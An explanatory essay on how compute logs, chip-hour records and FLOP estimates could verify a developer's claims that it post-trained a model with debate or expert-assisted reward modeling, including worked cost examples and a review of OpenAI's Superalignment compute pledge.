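# Using compute and workload records to check claims about how an AI model was post-trained

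## What compute records are asked to prove

Compute verification means checking an AI developer's claims about its work against records of the computing involved. These records include logs of which chips ran which jobs, readings from the chips themselves, electricity measurements, and saved parts of a computation that an outsider can rerun. Most research on the subject deals with very large training runs and the fear that someone is hiding one. The same records might also help check a claim that a developer trained its model with a particular, expensive method of oversight when a cheaper one was available.

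Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after the long first phase, in which it learns to predict text from large text collections. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and the training software strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

### The training loop and where oversight enters

Reinforcement learning repeats a loop. The model first generates rollouts, which are responses or whole transcripts. Each rollout is then scored by a person, an automatic check such as a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a separate model whose scores serve as rewards. In the policy update, the training software uses the scored rollouts to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The loop then starts again with the changed model.

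An oversight method helps people or weaker models judge a stronger model's work and turns those judgments into a training signal. In debate, models argue opposing sides of a question and a judge's verdict supplies the reward, so the method changes both what the model generates and how its output is scored. In expert-assisted reward modeling, most of the work comes before the training loop. Human specialists, perhaps with AI help, judge many answers, and the developer trains a reward model on those judgments. The loop then runs as usual. The policy update involves the same kind of arithmetic whichever method produced the scores.

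Both methods are expensive and slow, because debate makes models write a lot of extra text for each score, and specialists take time and charge by the hour. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to do less of this than it announces, and nobody can reliably determine the training method from the finished weights. Anyone relying on the developer's claim would want other evidence, whether a regulator that requires the method, a customer who pays extra for it, or a rival that adopted it on the understanding that everyone else would.

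### FLOP, chip-hours and utilization

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about 2 × 1,000³ = 2 × 10⁹ FLOP.

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever the chip computes. A thousand chips running for a week add up to 1,000 × 168 = 168,000 chip-hours.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak FLOP rate used for operations the model needs. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If it performed 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations that the model needed in that hour, utilization was 1.44 / 3.6 = 40%.

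Cluster logs record chip-hours, but the work that a training method requires is easiest to state in FLOP, and converting between the two requires a utilization rate. The week above contains about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP of useful work at 40% utilization, but only 1.2 × 10²³ at 20%. The developer knows the true rate far better than any outsider, which leaves a lot of room to argue about how much work was done, even when everyone agrees that the log is genuine.

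### From hidden training to overstated training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, and its framework shaped the field. It calls the developer the Prover and the auditor the Verifier, and models the Prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This setup comes from nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material.

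Shavit's design is meant to prove that no forbidden training run took place, partly by proving which other runs did. It has three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, so that an inspector can check whether retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a stock unknown to inspectors.

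Later work has mostly kept that focus. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) look at laws that use a training-compute threshold to identify potentially dangerous models, the EU's AI Act and the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110, and describe how a developer might stay below the threshold, such as by fine-tuning or reusing an existing model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting rules for the same thresholds, because ambiguity about what to count creates loopholes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, still addresses the original problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which considers how inspectors could expose a secret training run spread over many sites.

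In all these cases the developer gains by appearing to have used less compute, or by making forbidden computation look like something else. A cautious auditor therefore assumes that the chips did as much as physically possible. Suppose a rule caps compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the log shows the 168,000 chip-hours above. Assuming 40% utilization, the auditor gets 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the cap, and asks the developer about it.

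Suppose the developer claims to have spent *at least* 2 × 10²³ FLOP on debate training, and offers the same log as proof. An auditor who still assumes 40% utilization will accept the claim. A cautious auditor would assume the lowest plausible utilization, which gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and credit the developer with more only once it shows that its code ran faster. Similarly, an auditor looking for hidden training should count hours with no clear purpose as possible training, but an auditor testing an oversight claim should not count them as oversight. Assumptions that guard against hidden training can therefore favor the developer when the auditor is checking a claim about oversight.

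Tracking the chip supply matters less after this reversal, because a developer that wants credit for its debate training has no reason to run it on secret chips. The training transcripts matter more, because they are the part of Shavit's design that shows what did happen. Searching for unreported chips is still as relevant as before when the claim is about a share of computing. A developer that says a fifth of its computing went to oversight can raise that fraction by leaving other work out of the total.

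Shavit saw a version of this problem. Among the rules that monitoring might support, the paper lists requirements that developers apply safety training after the main run, and it notes that companies might otherwise avoid the upfront cost. It also says a Verifier could determine what fraction of training steps used reinforcement learning. But the framework explicitly excludes small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is likewise limited to thousands of AI chips used for several months. Two thousand chips used for two months come to roughly 2.9 million chip-hours, about seventeen times the total for the week in the example, so an expensive post-training run could fall well below the scale these designs are meant for.

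Companies' incentives to overstate their safety work have meanwhile become more concrete. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out rules on how companies use their compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the group's proposals as including a minimum share for transparent safety research. Such a minimum gives companies a reason to report a larger share than they actually use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every workload in chip-hours and divide the total into work that advances capabilities and work that does not. One of the attacks that worries them most is misclassifying capabilities work, which they add can happen without explicit deception. That seems right, because plenty of research both improves a model and makes it safer, and the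 employees who classify it will know which label their employer prefers.

### Four questions

"We trained this model with debate" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them can be close to worthless for the next.

1. *Was the computing consumed?* Logs and power measurements bear on this directly. A developer could also pass by running the chips on nothing useful.
2. *Was it this type of work?* Generating text and updating weights load a chip differently, so an auditor may be able to tell them apart without seeing any data. But serving customers also means generating text.
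3. *Was it this method?* Debate and ordinary reinforcement learning both consist of generating, scoring and updating. Shavit remarks that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, and the same goes for two ways of producing a reward. Here the auditor needs the contents: the arguments, the judge's instructions, the verdicts.
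4. *Did the result change the weights?* A developer could stage real debates, keep every transcript, and then train the released model on scores from a cheap reward model. To rule that out, the auditor has to connect the verdicts to the weights, for instance by repeating samples of the recorded training.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones. Questions three and four belong to the first part, which includes verifying that trained models "were generated as claimed". The first question depends on the second part, which involves checking whether declared work accounts for the computing available. They also warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule serves its purpose. For example, a developer could truthfully answer yes to all four questions about a debate procedure whose judge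 was easily fooled.

### The pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known compute claim about oversight research on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Part of the plan was to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, a family of methods that includes debate. The pledge covered research rather than the training of any one product, so it differs from a claim about how a model was post-trained, but an outsider would have needed much the same records to check it.

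No outsider had them. Ten months later, after the team's two leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune*, then reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a far smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, had written publicly that his team was at times "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

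This is decent evidence, though it is testimony. The sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the rest about when the trouble began, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike's public complaint fits it. They could not supply a measurement, which one of them said was because nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

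The announcement gave no size for the secured stock, but if it was 10,000 chips, the team should have had 2,000 in its first year on the first reading, 500 on the second, and 100 or 200 on the third. An auditor with a perfect log of every chip-hour at OpenAI could therefore have found the company in clear breach or exactly on schedule, depending on a definition the company had not given. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, whereas Kahn's sources described one team's allocation, so the company could have argued that safety work elsewhere counted towards the total.

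That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the commitment, in the first question of a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's (2024) paraphrase of his letter. If the paraphrase is accurate, the promise had become easier to keep, because "safety-related research" covers much more than the alignment of superintelligence, and "multiple years" has no end date.

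The team received 1–2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation in April. The figure is probably damning on the first two readings, but on the third it is what the early years were supposed to look like. An anonymous online account, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the team often worked on the oldest hardware. The sourcing is weak, but the claim points to a real problem with counting chip-hours, since an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one but delivers a fraction of the FLOP.

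Developers have kept publishing numbers of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Unlike the earlier 20%, this figure is an overhead on other work, so it comes to about 17% of the combined total (0.2 / 1.2). A month later, Anthropic released its own measurements, including an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). This claim is better defined than the 2023 pledge because it states a period and a denominator, though Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. The company also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside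 evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures.

It is an open question how precise those evaluators could be. Dean and Larsen think that their basic logging scheme would not withstand a company determined to evade it, and that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%. They want to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, which takes 64% of all computing in their example of a company's disclosure. An error of 6% may be tolerable for a share that large, but research with little effect on capabilities takes only 4% in the same example. If the error means percentage points of total computing, a company could report that smaller share at more than twice its true size and stay within the margin.

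## Predicting what debate training should consume

Nobody could check OpenAI's pledge of 20% because the company never said how to calculate it. "We trained this model with debate" is also too vague to check, since it would be true whether the developer ran a thousand debates on the last afternoon of training or fifty million over several months. The developer therefore has to say how much debate it ran. It should do so before anyone opens the logs, because a developer that has already added up its chip-hours can pick assumptions that reproduce the total.

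### What the developer has to declare

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the arithmetic scales with the number of tokens and the size of the model that processes them, so a usable declaration includes:

- the size of every model involved, in active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in processing any one token (many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time);
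- the number of debates, including those the developer later threw away;
- the number of turns in a debate and the average number of tokens per turn;
- the judge, which may be a person or a model, and for a model its size and how much it reads and writes per verdict;
- the share of debates that went into policy updates, how many tokens of each one the update processed, and how many times;
- the numerical precision, since an AI chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

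Developers will probably object most to disclosing model sizes, which many keep secret. If the judge were human, the prediction would exclude most of the reward computation, and an auditor would then need the kind of evidence that expert-assisted reward modeling produces.

### From the declaration to FLOP

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the computing in a reinforcement learning run into three parts:

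F_total = F_rollout + F_update + F_reward

The terms follow the stages of the training loop, and reward computing covers whatever model does the scoring. Wilhelm and Kao object that researchers usually publish only the total, although two runs with equal totals may have divided them very differently among the stages. They are interested in efficiency rather than auditing, but a claim about an oversight method is partly a claim about how the total was divided.

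Two rules of thumb supply the numbers. When a model reads or writes a token, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on a token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter: 2 for the same pass through the model and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. For debate training this gives

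F_total ≈ D × (2NT + 2RJ + 6NsU)

where D is the number of debates, N is the number of active parameters in the debating model, and T is the number of tokens it reads and writes per debate. R and J are the size of the judge model and the tokens it handles per debate. The developer uses a share s of the debates in updates, and each of those puts U tokens through the update. U has to include any text that the model sees only as context, since the update must process that text too.

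Anyone who applies Wilhelm and Kao's equations literally could count the reward model twice. In their appendix, they calculate rollout compute as c × (N + R) × T, where c is the compute per parameter per token and R is the size of the reward model. This already includes the reward model, but they also add F_reward to the total and give no formula for it.

The paper's results suggest that it counted the reward model once. It doesn't print its values for compute per token, but 2 for generation and 6 for a full update fit its figures well. Its experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it counts a LoRA update as about 85% of a full one, or 5.1. If the model trains on as many tokens as it generates, and no reward model is involved, updates should take 5.1 / (5.1 + 2) = 72% of the total, which is the share the paper reports for rewards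 based on fixed rules. With a 3-billion-parameter model in training and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the paper reports 44%, close to the 43% expected if the reward model is counted once and well above the 31% expected if it is counted twice. The debate formula above avoids counting the judge twice by leaving it out of the rollout term.

The rule of 2 also leaves out attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens to process each new one. Attention takes more computing per token as the text gets longer. A standard design with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has roughly 100 billion parameters. In this model, a token with 30,000 others before it needs about 4 × 80 × 10,000 × 30,000 ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP for attention, on top of the 2 × 10¹¹ from the rule. A long debate could therefore need up to 50% more computing than the simple formula predicts, though some newer models use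 forms of attention that need less.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and describe no real developer. Suppose a developer declares 500,000 debates of 60,000 tokens each, counting everything that the debaters and the judge read and wrote, with 100 billion active parameters in every model. The judge is the same size as the debaters and its tokens are already in the 60,000, so it needs no separate term. The rollouts take

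500,000 × 60,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The developer trains on all the debates, and the update processes 20,000 tokens of each:

500,000 × 20,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If utilization is 20% during rollouts and 40% during updates, the rollouts take about 8,400 H100-hours and the updates about 4,200. Rollouts therefore account for two thirds of the 12,600 hours, even though both phases use the same number of FLOP.

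Ordinary reinforcement learning would have used much of that total too. With one 20,000-token answer per question, scored by a fixed rule, rollouts would have taken 2,800 H100-hours and updates the same 4,200, for a total of 7,000. A developer that trained this way but claimed to have used debate would be 5,600 H100-hours short of the debate total. It could make up the difference by generating three answers to each question and training on only one.

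None of these quantities is large. A thousand H100s could do the whole job in about 13 hours. With 100 times as many debates (50 million), the job would require 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.26 million H100-hours, and would take the same thousand chips 53 days.

US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a reasonable stand-in for a frontier training run, although the largest recent runs have probably exceeded it. The smaller debate run would use 0.012% as much compute and the larger one 1.2%. In chip-hours, the shares are about 0.018% and 1.8%, if the frontier run achieves 40% utilization throughout. An auditor comparing the prediction with a large company's ledger could easily miss the smaller run because of rounding.

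### What real debates have cost

The 60,000 tokens come from an experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second instance of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. Both then made speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a version that used less compute, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. The experiment covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairs of models.

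| Debaters / judge | Task | Tokens, openings only | Tokens, full debate | Cost of full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 30,600 | 60,300 | $0.059 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 27,600 | 56,300 | $0.033 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 20,700 | 35,600 | $0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 43,400 | 89,900 | $0.49 |
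| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 57,200 | 107,900 | $1.55 |

A full debate used between 1.7 and 2.1 times as many tokens as the short version, and the extra speeches made little difference. In the three pairings where debate improved the judge's accuracy, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. A developer who read this could drop the rebuttals in good faith, use about half the tokens, and still say that it trained with debate. Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only the judging of answers, and that longer exchanges might still be useful in training. If an auditor predicts 60,000 tokens per debate and finds 30,000, the developer may simply have used a different definition of debate.

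The token total is also poor evidence that any debate took place. The same experiment included "consultancy", in which one model defends its own answer and no other model criticizes it. With the larger Qwen pair, consultancy used 38,000 tokens, more than the short debate. A judge that saw only an answer used 21,100 tokens by itself, about a third of the total for a full debate.

These figures are probably low for training. Elasky and colleagues reused saved answers and did not count the work of generating them, whereas a training run needs new answers from the current version of the model. The Qwen token counts, however, are too high. They are estimates based on the number of characters, and when the team reran five of the tasks, the provider's own counts were lower.

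Dollar costs are even harder to use for estimating FLOP, because they depend on what each provider charges for each model. The most expensive debates cost about 500 times as much as the cheapest but use only three times as many tokens. Half a million debates would cost $775,000 at the highest cost per debate and $1,500 at the lowest.

The Qwen results also show why a declaration should give the number of active parameters. The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters in total, of which 10 billion are active. An auditor who used the total would estimate about twelve times the compute that the developer's debaters needed.

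### Tokens, FLOP and cached text

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, studied a different kind of debate on 23 open models, most of them small. Three instances of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. A majority vote decided the result, with no judge. For comparison, the same model wrote nine independent answers, and a majority vote chose among them.

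The debates and the nine-sample vote each involve nine answers, and the debates generated only 1.06 times as many tokens. But they processed 3.42 times as many tokens in total, because the debaters repeatedly processed the transcript.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces that ratio. Suppose three debaters each write an answer of length L in each of three rounds, with the whole exchange in context. They write 9L in total. Each debater reads 3L of earlier answers in round two and 6L in round three, so together they read 27L. If the question is about a quarter as long as an answer, debate processes 3.4 times as many tokens as nine separate answers.

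The amount of computation this reading takes depends on the software. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for every token, which the server can store in a key-value cache. On the next turn, the model can reuse these results and process only the new text. In the three-round debate, each debater then processes two new answers per round instead of the whole exchange. Not counting the question's tokens, reading falls from 27L to 12L and the total from 36L to 21L. The transcripts are identical with or without caching, but multiplying all the tokens by 2N overstates the cached version's computation by about 70%.

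In the worked example, a cache that covered half of the 60,000 tokens would cut rollout compute from 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²¹. Elasky and colleagues do not separate new text from repeated text in their cost tables, so the tables don't show how large the saving would be in practice. (When they call their costs "warm-cache", they mean that saved answers are reused.) A declaration that gives only "tokens per debate" is therefore incomplete. The developer should report tokens generated, tokens newly read, and tokens served from the cache.

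Reading a token also takes less time than generating one, even though both use about the same FLOP, because a chip can read thousands of tokens at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate took only 1.61 times as long as the nine-sample vote, although it processed 3.42 times as many tokens.

The number of turns also doesn't determine how much the debaters write. On a set of very hard science questions, debates typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples, because the models adopted one another's answers in later rounds and stopped early. An auditor should ask for average lengths from actual transcripts rather than accept the maximum length the developer allowed.

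### Why rollouts take most of the time

Several groups have timed the stages of ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve debate. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 32 Nvidia H800 chips. Rollouts took 72% of the time on math problems, 66% on programming, and 71% on tasks where another model judged the answers. Policy updates took 21–23%, and scoring took the rest.

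Rollouts take a larger share of training time when answers are longer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, trained 32-billion-parameter models and found that rollouts took 84% of the time for programming and 91% for math when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95%. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured lower shares of 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning.

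There are two main reasons for this. First, to generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and the cached text from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them before fetching them again for the next token. Second, chips that finish early sit idle, because in many systems the update cannot start until every response in the batch is complete. Gao and colleagues found that the longest response was 25 to 32 times the typical length, and He and colleagues observed that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout stage.

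These measurements cast doubt on the 20% utilization in the worked example. Suppose that in the math run by Gao and colleagues, the update processed the same tokens the rollouts had generated. The update would have needed three times as many FLOP by the rules of thumb, yet it finished in less than a third of the time. The chips therefore did useful work about nine times as fast during updates as during rollouts. If updates ran at 40% utilization, rollouts ran at about 4%.

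Debates should achieve higher utilization than that, because much of the work is reading. If the chips read two thirds of the tokens at 40% utilization and generate the remaining third at 4%, the average is 10%. The rollouts in the example would take about 16,900 H100-hours instead of 8,400. This is a rough estimate based on someone else's model and hardware, but it suggests that 20% utilization is optimistic unless the developer has tuned its software well.

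Two developers could run identical debates on identical chips and differ by a factor of two in chip-hours if only one had tuned its training system well. RollPacker, built by Gao and colleagues, groups the questions that produce long answers so that they delay fewer batches. It completed the same training 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as veRL, a common training system. RhymeRL, built by He and colleagues, has a reported speedup of up to 2.6 times.

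Some of these methods save time by doing extra arithmetic. RollPacker starts more answers than it needs and stops the slow ones. RhymeRL guesses several tokens ahead from the model's earlier answers to the same question, then checks the guesses in a single pass. The discarded answers and wrong guesses use FLOP but do not appear in the final transcripts. The RhymeRL paper also describes systems that change the model's weights while it is still generating an answer, which makes the cached results out of date, so the model must process the text again. An auditor who works only from transcripts would miss this extra computation, so the declaration should name the training software and its settings.

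### Which numbers move the prediction most

The following variations on the worked example each change one assumption and leave the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | H100-hours | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,600 | 1.0 |
| 10 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion | 1,260 | 0.1 |
| Opening statements only (31,000 tokens) | 8,600 | 0.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic in rollouts, at the same utilization | 8,400 | 0.7 |
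| A judge with 10 billion active parameters handles 20,000 of the 60,000 tokens | 10,100 | 0.8 |
| A quarter of the debates go into updates | 9,500 | 0.8 |
| 10% utilization in rollouts | 21,100 | 1.7 |
| 4% utilization in rollouts | 46,300 | 3.7 |

Model size and the number of debates matter most, because the predicted compute is proportional to each and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Both are fairly easy to check, since an auditor with access to the model can count its active parameters, and can ask for the debate transcripts and count those too.

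Rollout utilization has the next largest effect. A developer with too few debates to explain its chip-hours could claim low utilization, so the auditor should measure the rate by having the developer do a timed run of a few hundred debates on the same hardware and software. Tokens per debate have a smaller effect, perhaps a factor of two, if the developer reports cached text separately.

The share of debates used in updates barely changes the total, although the claim depends on that share. If the developer staged all 500,000 debates but trained on the same amount of text scored by a reward model that takes little compute to run, the total would still match the prediction almost exactly.

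## Predicting what expert-assisted reward modeling should leave behind

Most of the cost of expert-assisted reward modeling, unlike that of debate, is specialists' time, which uses no chips. An auditor can predict fairly well what computing would accompany the specialists' work, but nearly all of that computing could have been done without them.

### The stages and their computing

Expert-assisted reward modeling extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes, people rank a model's outputs, and the developer combines the rankings when several people judged the same output, then trains a reward model on them. The expert-assisted method adds a step in which an AI model searches for evidence, summarizes a long answer or writes a critique for the expert to consider.

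As in the debate formula, the AI help takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training the reward model takes about 6. Scoring takes little compute by comparison. A conventional reward model outputs a single number, so it needs only one pass over a finished answer, and its weights stay fixed while the main model trains, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. Some reward models score each step of an answer instead, which may take several passes.

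### CriticGPT and what came after

OpenAI's Superalignment team built an early system of this kind. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code. The experts were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. In the assisted version, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted some of these comments but less often added their own. They wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help than alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did.

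CriticGPT searched through 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code. Training it also required its own contractor ratings, reward model and reinforcement learning, so the logs of such a project would contain each of these stages twice, once for the critic and once for the model it helps to train. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the better reviews led to a better final model, because the experiment would have cost too much.

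In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave raters an AI fact-checker. They recruited the raters online for general competence, not specialist expertise. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models 50 times. The team used the share of runs that agreed as the fact-checker's confidence. The raters supplied the verdict only where confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences (15%). This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found.

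The human share can be much smaller still. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million comparisons. Human annotators checked a small "gold" set under strict rules, and language models labeled a larger "silver" set using the gold examples as a guide. They trained the reward model on the silver labels and used the gold ones to find its mistakes. After eight rounds, a second stage labeled and filtered tens of millions more comparisons with no human annotation. Judging the final 26 million at 30 minutes each would have taken people 13 million hours. A developer could fairly call this human-guided reward modeling, but a customer who heard "trained on expert judgments" would probably expect a much larger human share.

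### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer claims that experts compared 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers and spent 30 minutes on each pair. That is 50,000 hours of work, or $5 million at $100 an hour. The assistant and the reward model each have 100 billion active parameters, and the assistant processes 20,000 tokens per comparison.

Training the reward model once on all the comparisons takes

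100,000 × 2,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 84 H100-hours at 40% utilization. The AI help takes

100,000 × 20,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 560 H100-hours at 20%. The developer then trains its main model on 500,000 answers of 20,000 tokens, as in the ordinary reinforcement learning run that served as a comparison for debate.

| Stage | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI help for the experts | 4 × 10²⁰ | 560 |
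| Training the reward model | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 84 |
| Scoring the answers | 2 × 10²¹ | 1,400 |
| Generating the answers and updating the main model | 8 × 10²¹ | 7,000 |

The developer could drop the experts, let the assistant choose the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model on its choices. This would save $5 million and leave every row of the table unchanged. If the developer also dropped the assistant and bought careless labels from a crowd, the total would fall by only 6%. Running the rollouts at 17% utilization instead of 20% would make up the difference.

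The compute could also be much higher than predicted with no change in the experts' hours. If the assistant produced its help 50 times per comparison, as the DeepMind fact-checker did, the first row would grow from 560 to about 28,000 H100-hours. The experts' hours could also vary widely without changing the compute. Making 100,000 judgments would take 83,000 hours at the pace of OpenAI's contractors, but between 4,000 and 7,700 hours at the pace of DeepMind's raters, who averaged between 13 and 25 sentences an hour in different experiments.

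An auditor therefore learns almost nothing about whether the experts did the work from total chip-hours. A total far below 9,000 would count against the claim that the developer trained the main model as described, but a matching total would be just as likely if the developer had never hired any experts.

### What the assistant's log can show

The log of individual requests to the assistant is more useful, provided it records the time, the user's account and the number of tokens. Suppose 200 experts each work 30 hours a week. They finish in a little over eight weeks, and if the assistant responds to them live and they keep the same hours, it occupies about two H100s during working hours and none at night. Two chips would be too few to notice in the power readings of a large cluster, but the request log should show the daily pattern clearly. Experts in several time zones would blur the overall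 pattern, though each account should still show no requests while its owner sleeps.

The pauses should also be long enough for the experts to read the answers. Two 1,000-token answers come to roughly 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An account that moves on after ten seconds is not reading them. The 20,000 tokens in the worked example are about 15,000 words, which would take an hour to read, but the experts spend only half an hour on each comparison. Most of those tokens would have to be web pages, discarded drafts or other text that only the assistant processed. The developer should report how much text the experts saw.

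Session counts should roughly match the number of comparisons, allowing for tasks that experts declined (4% in OpenAI's study) and pairs that several people judged. Real records are also uneven. In the first DeepMind experiment, 475 people rated an average of 42 sentences each, and their speeds differed enough that Jain and colleagues capped the number of ratings per person in the analysis. In later experiments, they asked for 256 hours of rating and got an average of 185. If a log showed 200 experts who each completed exactly 500 comparisons, an auditor should question whether those experts were real.

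However, a genuine project might leave no such trail. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences to send to people, so that computing had to happen before the assisted sessions. Similarly, a developer could generate all its critiques over a weekend and show experts the stored text over the next two months. The timing evidence would then be in the rating website's records, and the website needs no AI chips. Skywork's rules allowed annotators to consult search engines and leading AI assistants, and if another company runs the assistant, the computing happens on that company's chips. A developer might also have good reason to give its experts no AI help. By DeepMind's third round of experiments, the raters had become more accurate, and the evidence display that had helped them earlier no longer made a measurable difference.

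A developer would find it harder to explain stages that happened in the wrong order. The experts' comparisons must exist before a reward model can train on them, and the reward model must exist before the main model can train on its scores. If the reward model finished training in March and half the expert sessions took place in April, those sessions did not contribute to it. The auditor should apply this test to each version of the reward model, since labeling and training often alternate, as they did in the eight Skywork rounds. Elasky and colleagues note that developers often collect human labels well in advance, so a long gap between labeling and training is no cause for suspicion.

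Invoices, time sheets and payments to 200 named people are better evidence than the compute and workload records, because faking them requires getting outsiders to lie or actually moving money. A script could imitate the assistant sessions by copying the timing of a few hundred real ones, adding random variation and having a model enter the verdicts. It would use about as much compute as the real sessions, 560 H100-hours, which would cost $5,600 even at a high estimate of $10 an hour.

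Even genuine sessions with genuine experts don't show that the experts used their own judgment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Something like this happened in the fact-checking experiments, where raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

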